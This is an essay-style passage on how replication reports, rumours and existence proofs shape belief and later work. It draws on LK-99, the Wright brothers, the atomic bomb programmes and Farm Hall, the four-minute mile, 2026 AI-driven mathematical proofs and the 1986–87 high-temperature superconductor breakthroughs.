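Nine days later Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, reported from New Delhi that they had followed the recipe but found no superconductivity at room temperature. The same day, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published more encouraging theoretical calculations, which suggested that the material might have flat bands, an arrangement of electron energies that sometimes accompanies superconductivity. On 1 August a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology posted a video of a tiny flake partly levitating.

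Both were weak confirmations, because the calculations rested on a crystal structure that nobody had verified, and many ordinary magnetic materials will rise at one end over a magnet. Garisto reported in a *Nature* news article of August 2023 that Derrick VanGennep, a former Harvard physicist, had imitated the Korean video with a disc of compressed graphite and iron filings. In *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples* (2023), Guo, Li and Jia of Peking University reported that some small pieces of their own material half-levitated, and that the samples were ferromagnetic, like iron.

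The drop in resistivity at 104.8 °C still had to be explained. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised that temperature as close to the one at which copper sulfide changes its structure, and the Korean team had reported copper sulfide in its sample. As Garisto recounts, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested whether copper sulfide could explain the drop by preparing one sample with 5 per cent copper sulfide and another with 70 per cent. As the samples cooled, the resistivity of the first rose smoothly, while that of the second plunged near 112 °C. On 14 August a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart reported that it had grown pure crystals of LK-99, which were purple, transparent and insulating. On 16 August, 25 days after the first papers, *Nature* published its account of how researchers had solved the puzzle.

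A group in Houston later re-examined the same evidence more slowly. For *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) made two samples containing copper sulfide and one without it. They qualitatively reproduced the electrical and magnetic anomalies of the original papers, but not the partial levitation. The anomalies appeared only when copper sulfide was present, including in pure copper sulfide. The sample without copper sulfide had a very high resistivity, more than 100 billion ohm-centimetres.

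The measurements behind LK-99 replicated well in one sense, because anyone who followed the recipe was likely to make copper sulfide and see the drop in resistance it causes. But this was about as likely whether or not LK-99 was a superconductor, so a second laboratory's report of the drop should have changed belief very little.

People who bet on the question were slow to allow for this. The Intrinsic Perspective's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets* reports that the price on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, reached 66 per cent at 11 p.m. on 31 July, within minutes of a widely shared post about a theoretical paper. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) reports that prices on two real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, peaked in the 40s to 50s, and puts the price at 5 to 10 per cent by the end of August. Its author, who had bet against LK-99,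 thinks the prices followed media excitement while the best physicists he knew were very sceptical.

Forecasts differed partly because the questions were worded differently. The Metaculus question *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) shows a community forecast of 10 per cent. A claim can fail its first test and pass a later one, so this forecast should have been lower than the market prices, which concerned any successful replication. But the first replication would have to be quite unreliable to explain a gap between 10 and 50 per cent.

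### The Wrights, 1903 to 1908

Observers can also change their beliefs too slowly. The Wright brothers made four flights in front of five local witnesses near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they were flying over a pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, where Wilbur Wright circled for 39 minutes and covered about 24 miles. The brothers then stopped flying for two and a half years. They feared that competitors would copy the machine, and they tried to sell it to governments without showing it first.

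A few people had better evidence than the public. Octave Chanute had seen one of the 1904 flights. Amos Root, a beekeeper, saw the machine fly its first full circle that September and described it in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. Most newspaper readers had only the brothers' word or a garbled version of it. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* wrote that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars", adding that it is difficult to fly and easy to say that one has flown. In the terms of the model, the editors thought a liar was about as likely as a flier to make the claim, so it hardly changed their odds.

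*Scientific American* went further that January and treated the lack of news as evidence against the Wrights. It reasoned that if they had made such flights, American reporters would have found out. This kind of argument is legitimate, but only if reporters are looking. The brothers had invited the press to their pasture in May 1904, but a failing engine and a lack of wind limited the machine to a short hop, and the reporters lost interest. After its January article, the magazine wrote to people said to have seen the later flights. Their replies convinced it, and by April it was defending the claim.

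Meanwhile, flying itself was becoming less surprising. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres before a crowd in Paris in November 1906, and Henry Farman completed a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908. These flights made it more plausible that the Wrights had flown at all. They were weaker evidence that two bicycle makers had been flying for half an hour at a time in 1905, since the best French pilots were still struggling to turn in 1908.

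On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew at a racecourse near Le Mans. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but he banked into his turns, circled the course and landed where he meant to. Several French aviators watched, including Louis Blériot and Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent doubter who soon admitted he had been wrong. Larger crowds saw more flights over the following days. In September Orville Wright flew for more than an hour at Fort Myer, near Washington, and on the last day of the year Wilbur stayed up for two hours and twenty minutes.

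The first flight at Le Mans was much shorter than the 39-minute flight of 1905 but changed far more minds. A private claim of such a flight could come from honest inventors, mistaken ones or frauds, but a crowd that included hostile experts was very unlikely to report a controlled flight that did not happen. In the model, the weight of a report grows without limit as the chance of a false report approaches zero. Repeated flights ruled out a lucky gust. Aviators could also see how well the machine turned, the part of the claim they had most reason to doubt.

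In the model, all players see all the evidence, so they all hold the same belief. Between 1903 and 1908, people plainly did not have the same evidence about powered flight. A farmer beside the pasture could be certain of it, while an editor in Paris had good reason to be unsure. The editor did not have evidence as good as the farmer's until the flights of 1908.

### Shared errors, degrees of success and false reports

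In the worked example, the second report raises belief from 0.58 to 0.93 only because it is independent of the first. Suppose instead that the second laboratory is quite likely to repeat any mistake the first one made, so that its report is only twice as likely if the project is feasible as if it is not. Belief then rises to 0.73. If the second laboratory is sure to repeat the mistake, belief stays at 0.58.

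Soviet chemists described polywater in 1962 as a new and thicker form of water. According to Ackermann, the subject took off only after an American group confirmed the discovery in 1969. Publications rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970 and stopped in 1974. Polywater's strange properties came from impurities, and the American samples were impure too. Repeating the original recipe closely is a good test of whether the first team described its work honestly, but it can reproduce the team's errors along with its results. The most useful samples of LK-99 were made differently from the original recipe. The Stuttgart team grew its crystals without sulfur, so no copper sulfide could form in them.

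Feasibility also comes in degrees. In 1903 the Wrights flew for 59 seconds into a strong wind, but their machine could not yet carry a passenger across a county. In August 2023 a group at Southeast University in Nanjing reported very low resistance in one flake of LK-99 below about −163 °C. Critics doubted the measurement, and even a correct one would have done little to support the claim that LK-99 superconducts at room temperature, since other materials were already known to superconduct at such temperatures as the group reported. A forecaster can keep a separate probability for each version of a claim and ask which versions a given report supports.

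The success rate λ raises a similar difficulty, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. In the example, λ was 0.1, and 20 years of failure lowered belief from 0.5 to 0.12. If a feasible project would take 50 years on average, λ is 0.02, and the same failures lower belief only to 0.40. The rate can also change as tools improve. Failures with heavy steam engines in the 1890s were poor evidence of what someone could do with a light petrol engine ten years later.

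Outsiders may not see failed experiments, because laboratories have little reason to publish them. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* points out that only a few papers in this literature drop the assumption that everyone can observe everyone else's efforts and results. When laboratories do not report their failures, outsiders will be too hopeful about a project that many have secretly tried, and when someone reports a success, they will not know how many attempts it took.

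The false-report rate is the hardest number to find. Kumar and colleagues note that researchers had claimed room-temperature superconductivity several times before LK-99 and that other laboratories had never reproduced it. A bettor who used that record to give a new claim a one-in-a-hundred chance of being true would have needed evidence about 190 times more likely to come from a real superconductor than from a material that was not one to justify the price of 66 per cent. A half-floating sample was far weaker evidence than that. But a record that contains only false claims doesn't directly show what a true one would look like, so a careful bettor could have chosen quite different numbers.

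How far a first report should change belief depends heavily on how much likelier the report is if the project is feasible than if it is not. In the worked example, a ratio of 3 raises belief from 0.12 to 0.29, while a ratio of 100 raises it to 0.93. A forecaster who cannot choose between these ratios will learn more from finding out how the result could be wrong than from refining the starting belief. For LK-99, that meant asking what else in the sample changes at 104.8 °C.

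## How much it helps to know that something can be done

Once a success is beyond doubt, rivals know that it can be done. They may also learn roughly which approach worked, and sometimes the detailed method. Knowing only that something can be done is called having an existence proof, and people often suppose that a capable rival needs little more.

The model from the previous section helps separate these kinds of knowledge. Suppose a year's work costs 1, success is worth 30, and a feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year. A year's work is then worth 3 if the project is feasible, so a group that looks only at the year ahead will work on the project if it puts the chance of feasibility above one in three. News of a rival's success raises that chance to 1, so a group that had put it at 0.2 will now start. A group that had put it at 0.5 was already working, and it still faces an average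 wait of ten years.

Knowing which approach works shortens the wait. If a well-funded group divides its effort evenly among four approaches, and only one of them can work, its average wait is 40 years. Learning which approach succeeded cuts that to 10.

News of a success usually also reveals something about how it was achieved. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that only Szilard and Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in the years before physicists knew of fission. After fission became public knowledge in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently, all within about a week. Knowing that neutrons could split uranium made the idea of a chain reaction much easier to reach.

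### A pound of uranium

Sometimes a calculation is enough to change what people think is feasible. Early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb assumed natural uranium and came to tons, far more than an aeroplane could carry. In the autumn of 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, published a theory of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into his formulae because physicists knew the values he needed only roughly. Around February 1940 his colleague Otto Frisch asked him what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235, the light isotope that makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

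In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, written for the British government, Frisch and Peierls (1940) put the "critical size" at about one pound. They admitted that isotope separation methods were slow and that nobody had yet applied the recent ones to uranium, but they called the difficulties "by no means insuperable" and the cost "certainly not prohibitive".

They were too optimistic on both counts. A pound was much too little, and separating the isotopes took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Ord describes the uranium route as larger than any earlier industrial project. But the memorandum was right that a rich country at war could build a bomb, and its estimate in pounds gave officials a reason to investigate that earlier estimates in tons had not.

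The British then had to persuade the Americans. They sent their findings, the MAUD report, to Lyman Briggs, who ran the small American programme, but he filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the results directly, and the two argued for the project in Washington. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

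Believing that it could be done plainly helped a great deal here, but the episode does not separate the effect of that belief from other influences. The British also told the Americans how to do part of the work, by pointing out a flaw in their approach that the Americans had missed for two years. And money for weapons became much easier to find after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

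### Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. On 6 August the physicists heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. Their conversations come unusually close to an experiment on how much it helps to know that something can be done, because they were experts who had learned of the success but had no access to the method.

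At dinner, the German physicists held at Farm Hall refused to believe the news of the atomic bomb. Werner Heisenberg said "I don't believe a word of the whole thing," according to the British report in *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published online by the German history archive GHDI. In the fuller excerpts in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. Told that it had not, he concluded that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing. At the same dinner, his protégé Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker argued that knowing something can be done helps others do it. If the job was easy and the Allies knew it, he said, they also knew that "we will soon find out how to do it".

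The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock convinced the physicists, and they began to guess how the Americans had separated the isotopes. Paul Harteck suggested enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, which sort atoms by mass. Karl Wirtz suggested photochemistry or diffusion. The Manhattan Project had relied on diffusion and on an electromagnetic method derived from the mass spectrograph, which together took about half its budget. So the physicists named both main methods in one evening, along with photochemistry, which was wrong.

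However, several of them had already worked on isotope separation during the war, and they now knew the scale of the American effort. Heisenberg spoke of 180,000 people. A workforce of that size suggested that the Americans had used known laboratory methods on a huge scale, and Harteck reasoned this way when he imagined a hundred thousand mass spectrographs.

Heisenberg's own progress is more striking. Late that night he told Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, because he had never believed anyone could get it pure. He then calculated that it would take about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy show that he had made an arithmetical slip and, more seriously, had misunderstood the problem. On 14 August, eight days after the news, he outlined a proper calculation to his colleagues.

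Heisenberg had known the necessary physics for years. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist in Munich, writes that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years, and that neither Germany nor, probably, its enemies could build one during the war. His wartime report to German Army Ordnance contained many equations about reactors but no derivation for a bomb. He learned from Hiroshima that someone had built one during the war, and that made the calculation worth doing. Frisch's question had given Peierls a similar reason to calculate five years earlier.

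The quick recovery could have another explanation. The physicists soon began to say that they had understood the bomb all along and had chosen not to build it. Max von Laue, who was there, wrote in 1959 that Weizsäcker had led the discussions in which this version took shape. If it were true, Heisenberg would have learned nothing from Hiroshima except that he no longer had to hide what he knew. But he made his mistakes in a private talk with Hahn, unaware that anyone was listening. Weizsäcker himself had offered the German Weapons Bureau an idea for a nuclear explosive in 1940. Bernstein and Cassidy dismiss the story, and Heisenberg's mistakes are good evidence that they are right.

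Explaining a bomb in a lecture is also much easier than building one, and the German programme had not tackled the hard practical problems. The physicists' regrets were mostly about money and nerve. Harteck said they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, its physicists would have been beheaded. Proof in 1942 that a bomb could be built would have removed much of that fear, but Germany would still have lacked the workmen.

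### The Soviet bomb

Hahn and Heisenberg also disagreed that night about whether the Soviet Union could follow. Heisenberg thought it could, since it had good people such as Landau, and told Hahn, "There is not much to it if you know the fission." Hahn thought the Americans and British were far better at separating isotopes.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, American intelligence analysts had estimated that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. Their most probable date was off by almost four years because of what they did not know about the Soviet programme. People sometimes cite this gap to show how fast a rival can move once it knows that something is possible, but it does not measure how much that knowledge helped the Soviets. The analysts made their estimate nearly four years after Hiroshima and knew that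 Soviet physicists had heard of it.

The Soviet programme had a lot of other help. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet designers based their first device closely on it. In August 1945 the US government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth report left out the weapon's design but identified which ways of producing the fissile material had worked, and a Russian translation soon followed. The Soviet Union also took uranium from occupied Germany. Ord reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, said this uranium brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year.

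The Soviet programme also gained far more resources. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme that came to employ hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners. This increase makes it hard to isolate the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible, because that knowledge should itself attract resources. Soviet spies had been reporting on the Allied work since 1941, but the programme stayed small until Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work. However, Stalin also now knew that a rival had the weapon, and the end of the war freed people and money, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from each.

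The length of the atomic bomb programmes is more informative. The United States took about three years from major commitment to first test. The Soviet Union took four, with a stolen design. Britain took nearly six, from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, although some of its scientists had helped to build the American bombs. Both followers were poorer than the United States, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that what they already knew saved them much of the work. The American programme employed one in every thousand Americans at its peak, largely because it had to build enormous plants, and the followers had to build plants too.

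A follower can also copy the wrong method. Wartime teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tried to separate uranium isotopes with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor innovations, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams could have succeeded if they had not committed so early to one basic design. Someone studying the Manhattan Project in 1945 would have learned that two very expensive methods worked, and might well have concluded that the cheap centrifuge method did not.

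### The Nth Country Experiment

From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested how much outsiders could do with public knowledge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes how the laboratory hired physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a bomb with a "militarily significant yield" from unclassified sources. D. A. Dobson and D. N. Pipkorn began the work. Pipkorn left after a few months and R. W. Selden replaced him, so two people did most of it.

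They found much of what they needed in the library. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and its Soviet equivalent had spread a great deal of information about civilian nuclear energy, and Dobson said that such material greatly reduced the preliminary experiments anyone would have to do. The pair chose a harder kind of weapon over a simpler one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. After three years they had designed a weapon that was too large for a missile but small enough for a lorry or an aeroplane.

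The public record does not settle whether the design would have worked, though popular accounts often say it would have. Dobson and Selden believed they had succeeded, partly because when they presented the work to people with security clearances, civilian officials seemed stunned and scientists did not seem surprised. But F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed the design for the laboratory, wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the pair's numbers, and that the pair's confidence in the yield was unwarranted. The government has blacked out much of the report, including the outcome. Wellerstein, the historian who analysed Szilard's patent, points out that nothing in the published text suggests that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to perform as they said.

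Even a clear success would have covered only part of the task, because the participants never had to obtain plutonium or build anything. They estimated that a processing plant would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The study also cannot show how much it helped just to know that a bomb was possible, because the participants had other help. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and the participants knew from the start which kinds had worked. They also had a good deal of published physics.

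### Skill that papers do not carry

Two capable people with a library made at least some progress on designing a bomb on paper. Physical devices can be harder to reproduce, because making them work may require tacit knowledge, meaning skill that written accounts do not convey. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in a 1974 paper on the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. British laboratories that tried to build their own knew that the laser worked and could read published descriptions of how. Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and some with such contacts still failed for a time.

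Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar case about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers described judgment that newcomers acquired over years of working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that this judgment could fade if it went unused for long enough, and that a later generation would then have to reinvent part of it, even though everyone would still know that nuclear weapons were possible.

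This evidence counts heavily against the idea that knowing something can be done is most of what a follower needs. The laboratories that failed to build a TEA laser already knew that it could be built and which approach worked. But Collins studied a small number of laboratories in the first few years after an invention, when anyone who was stuck could telephone or visit a colleague, so their failure to succeed alone does not show that they never would have. The Canadians had built the laser with nobody to ask. The need for tacit knowledge delays followers, and the delay depends on how long they take to rediscover the skill by trial and error.

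### The four-minute mile

The best-known story about the effect of knowing that something can be done comes from athletics. Everyone supposedly thought it impossible to run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it at Oxford on 6 May 1954. In the popular telling, his success freed other runners from that belief, and dozens of them followed within about a year. The story has one advantage as a test, which is that other runners did not need a secret method from Bannister, so his example could help them mainly by changing what they believed.

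For more than a year after Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes, only one other man did so, fewer than is often claimed. John Landy of Australia ran 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days after Bannister's race. Three more men broke four minutes in a single race in London on 28 May 1955.

The record itself had been falling for decades, as these selected marks show.

| Date | Runner | World record |
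|---|---|---|
| August 1923 | Paavo Nurmi | 4:10.4 |
| July 1933 | Jack Lovelock | 4:07.6 |
| August 1937 | Sydney Wooderson | 4:06.4 |
| July 1945 | Gunder Hägg | 4:01.4 |
| May 1954 | Roger Bannister | 3:59.4 |
| June 1954 | John Landy | 3:58.0 |
| July 1957 | Derek Ibbotson | 3:57.2 |
| August 1958 | Herb Elliott | 3:54.5 |

Between 1923 and 1945 the mile record fell by 9 seconds, or about 0.41 seconds a year. At that pace someone would have run under four minutes in about 1949, and the record would have been about 3:57.8 by the time Bannister ran 3:59.4 in 1954. The war is the most likely reason for the delay. Sweden was neutral, so Hägg and his rival Arne Andersson could keep racing, and they took nearly 5 seconds off the record between 1942 and 1945, while most runners elsewhere lost years of training and competition. Swedish officials then banned both men for accepting money, and the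 record stood for almost nine years while a new generation grew up.

Some runners may have gained confidence from Bannister's sub-four-minute mile, but the records give little reason to think the effect was large. The mile record did fall by 4.9 seconds in just over four years after his run, which fits the idea of a mental barrier. But it had fallen even faster in wartime Sweden, where nobody had just broken a barrier, and by 1958 it was only about 1.5 seconds ahead of the old trend. A sport catching up after a war would produce much the same pattern. Landy's improvement also fits the idea, since he had run close to 4:02 several times before 1954 without getting further. But when Landy ran faster in Finland, he had Chris Chataway, one of Bannister's pacemakers, chasing him. Hägg had come within 0.6 per cent of four minutes in 1945, so serious milers already had little doubt that it could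 be done.

### Two rumours in September 2026

Knowing that a result is possible could matter more in mathematics, where reproducing it doesn't require a factory. On 11 September 2026, Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received a text message asking whether he was close to settling the Unique Games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that he thought it was a joke until more messages arrived. There was a rumour that OpenAI had a proof and might publish it any day.

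Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point gets a colour and every link has a rule. In a unique game, the colour at one end of a link leaves exactly one permitted colour at the other. Khot conjectured that when some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even a small fraction of them. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

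Minzer and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had already proved a related result in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). The rules in that problem are looser, because a colour at one end can leave four choices at the other, but the problem stays hard even when some colouring satisfies every rule. It follows that even if a network can be properly coloured with three colours, finding a proper colouring with any fixed larger number of colours is also NP-hard. Researchers had previously known this only for up to five colours.

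The rumour led Fei and colleagues to post their proof sooner but did not change their method. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, they had found the proof by April, after several failed attempts, by combining ideas from those attempts with a new error-correcting code. They were still writing it up when they heard the rumour. Three days later they posted 95 pages, with a first-page note explaining that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not what they wanted. Some sections contained little besides definitions, theorems and proofs. They posted a polished version on 8 October. They state that the ideas and the approach are their own and that they used ChatGPT for polishing and proofreading.

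OpenAI published its proof of the full conjecture on 6 October, with a certificate from the proof-checking language Lean. The rumour could hardly have helped anyone find the proof's method. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She described the proof's central code as "completely new" and "bizarre", and unlike the ones specialists normally use. But because Minzer's group already had its theorem, the race is not evidence of how much the same rumour would have helped researchers who were still stuck.

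Ten days earlier, another rumour had started a project from scratch. On 1 September OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the rumour and a jump in the ability of a new internal model led the company to try the model on all the open problems. Nearly 100 AI agents working together first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had proved that a fluid that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit.

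The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to try the Navier–Stokes problem, but it was partly wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI therefore had no proof that its problem could be solved, only a mistaken belief that someone might have solved it. It also didn't know which answer to expect, so it told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a disproof.

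What else OpenAI learned is disputed. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI knew part of the approach, and the case is weaker evidence of how much it helps to know only that something can be done. The new model also complicates the case, since OpenAI might soon have tried it on the same problems anyway.

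The episode fits the simple model at the start of this section, in which belief matters most to a group that could work on a problem but has not thought it worth attempting. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the computing would have cost about $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could afford that much more easily than a mathematics department could. It could also redirect its agents in an afternoon, whereas Beria, after changing his mind, needed years to build reactors. Willison asks whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists is now enough to set off a race.

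Something similar is happening in computer security. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who found that AI agents could track down an unpublished software flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. From such a rumour, a searcher learns that a flaw exists, which program to look in, and perhaps which part. Anthropic and OpenAI gave away less in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography but did not name the algorithms.

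## How work spreads in the months after a breakthrough

Work after a breakthrough usually passes through four stages. First, another group repeats the result. Next, researchers improve on it by the same measure, such as by achieving superconductivity at a higher temperature. Then they extend the method to related cases, such as a similar material or theorem. Finally, people in other fields use the result for their own purposes. The stages often overlap, and some take much longer than others. High-temperature superconductors went through the first three in about six months, but almost forty years later they are still uncommon outside laboratories.

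### The ceiling near 30 K

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury, at about 4 kelvins (K), or 4 Celsius degrees above absolute zero (−273 °C). By 1973 the highest known superconducting temperature was about 23 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium, and it did not rise for the next thirteen years.

Many physicists thought superconductivity could not occur at temperatures much higher than those already reached. According to the standard theory, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, electrons in a superconductor form pairs. Electrons normally repel each other, but an electron passing through a crystal pulls the positive ions slightly towards it, and this disturbance attracts a second electron. Vibrations of the crystal therefore hold the pairs together, and any limit on this attraction also limits the temperature at which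 pairs survive.

William McMillan predicted a maximum of 30 to 40 K. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* traces his figure to the properties of the materials he had investigated, so it was closer to an extrapolation than to a law. Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson gave a more general argument in 1972. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir by a former student in Ginzburg's Moscow group, restates it in modern terms. Let λ be the strength of the attraction and μ the strength of the repulsion. Cohen and Anderson argued that λ could not exceed μ, because the crystal would become unstable. Superconductivity is still possible because the attraction acts more slowly than the repulsion, which lets the electrons partly avoid each other. This reduces the repulsion to

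μ* = μ / (1 + μ ln(*E*/θ)),

where *E* is the energy scale of the repulsion and θ that of the vibrations, both expressed as temperatures. The temperature at which superconductivity begins is then roughly

*T* = θ exp(−1 / [λ/(1 + λ) − μ*]).

Faster vibrations raise the prefactor θ, but they also bring θ closer to *E*, so the repulsion weakens less. When λ equals μ, the maximum temperature is *T* = *E* exp(−4 − 3/λ). If *E* is ten electron volts, or about 116,000 K, and λ is 0.7, this maximum is about 29 K.

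The mistake was in the stability condition. Cohen and Anderson assumed that a certain measure of the crystal's response to electric fields, ε, must be positive. The correct condition is that 1/ε must be less than 1. This also allows negative values of ε, so the attraction can be stronger than the repulsion. David Kirzhnits proved this in Moscow in 1976. He and two colleagues had examined essentially the same argument two years before Cohen and Anderson published it, but an English translation took three years to appear.

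*Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025) reports that Cohen eventually accepted the objection but Anderson never did. Many physicists still believed in a limit of 30 to 40 K in 1986, ten years after Kirzhnits's proof. The limit was wrong even for lattice vibrations, the mechanism it described, because hydrogen-rich compounds that superconduct this way have since passed it by a wide margin.

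Thirteen years without a new record would probably have lowered expectations even without the theory, and some laboratories had given up for that reason. Paul Grant of IBM closed a programme on organic superconductors in 1984, after it had reached only about 10 K.

### From Zurich to New York

The lack of progress with metals led Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, to try oxides. Their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides* (1987), describes how they looked for oxides containing metal ions that distort the crystal around them, which they hoped would strengthen the attraction between electrons. They started with nickel compounds in 1983 and found nothing for two years.

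In late 1985 Bednorz came across a French paper on an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper as a possible catalyst. He made a series of samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and then a long holiday delayed the measurements until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had changed the composition and heat treatment so that the drop began at 35 K. They were also lucky, because their method failed to produce the French compound, which does not superconduct, and produced a mixture containing one that does.

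Bednorz and Müller knew that many earlier reports of superconductivity at high temperatures could not be reproduced. They did not yet have an instrument for the magnetic test that would settle the matter, so they put "Possible" in the title of their paper, which appeared in September 1986. Most physicists ignored it. Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, mention the earlier false alarms, the missing magnetic data and the general view that oxides are insulators. But groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing had been searching for oxide superconductors for years and saw at once why the paper mattered.

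On 28 November a Japanese newspaper reported that Shoji Tanaka's group in Tokyo had confirmed the result. On 4 December Paul Chu of the University of Houston ended a conference talk in Boston about a different oxide by announcing that his group had confirmed it too. Koichi Kitazawa of the Tokyo group then told the audience that his colleagues also had the magnetic evidence. Bednorz and Müller recall that people who had paid no attention to their work suddenly became alert.

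Chu's group was already trying to improve on the Zurich result. Squeezing the material raised its superconducting temperature to 40 K and then to about 52 K. Chu reasoned that smaller atoms might have the same effect as pressure, because they let the crystal shrink. On 12 January 1987 a sample in Houston showed a magnetic sign of superconductivity at about 96 K, but the sign had vanished by the next day, and the group could not reproduce it in two weeks of work. On 29 January Chu's former student Maw-Kuen Wu telephoned from Alabama, where his team had seen a promising drop in resistance in a compound with yttrium in place of lanthanum. Wu brought the sample to Houston the next day, and it superconducted reliably at about 93 K. The paper appeared on 2 March.

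The new compound could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K. Earlier superconductors needed liquid helium, which is expensive and hard to handle. *High-temperature superconductors of the family (RE)Ba2Cu3O7-delta and their application* (2018) describes the change as a move from "helium" to "nitrogen" technology. The new compound also made the experiment easy to repeat. Dozens of groups repeated it and needed only days to isolate the superconducting part of the mixture. According to APS News' *Reliving the Good Old Days* (2007), even high school students made the compound.

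Within weeks, the Houston group replaced a little of the yttrium with gadolinium, a strongly magnetic element that should have damaged the superconductivity, and saw no effect. They concluded that the yttrium only held the crystal together, so other elements of similar size might work in its place. By 17 March they had submitted a paper on a family of such compounds, most of them superconducting above 90 K.

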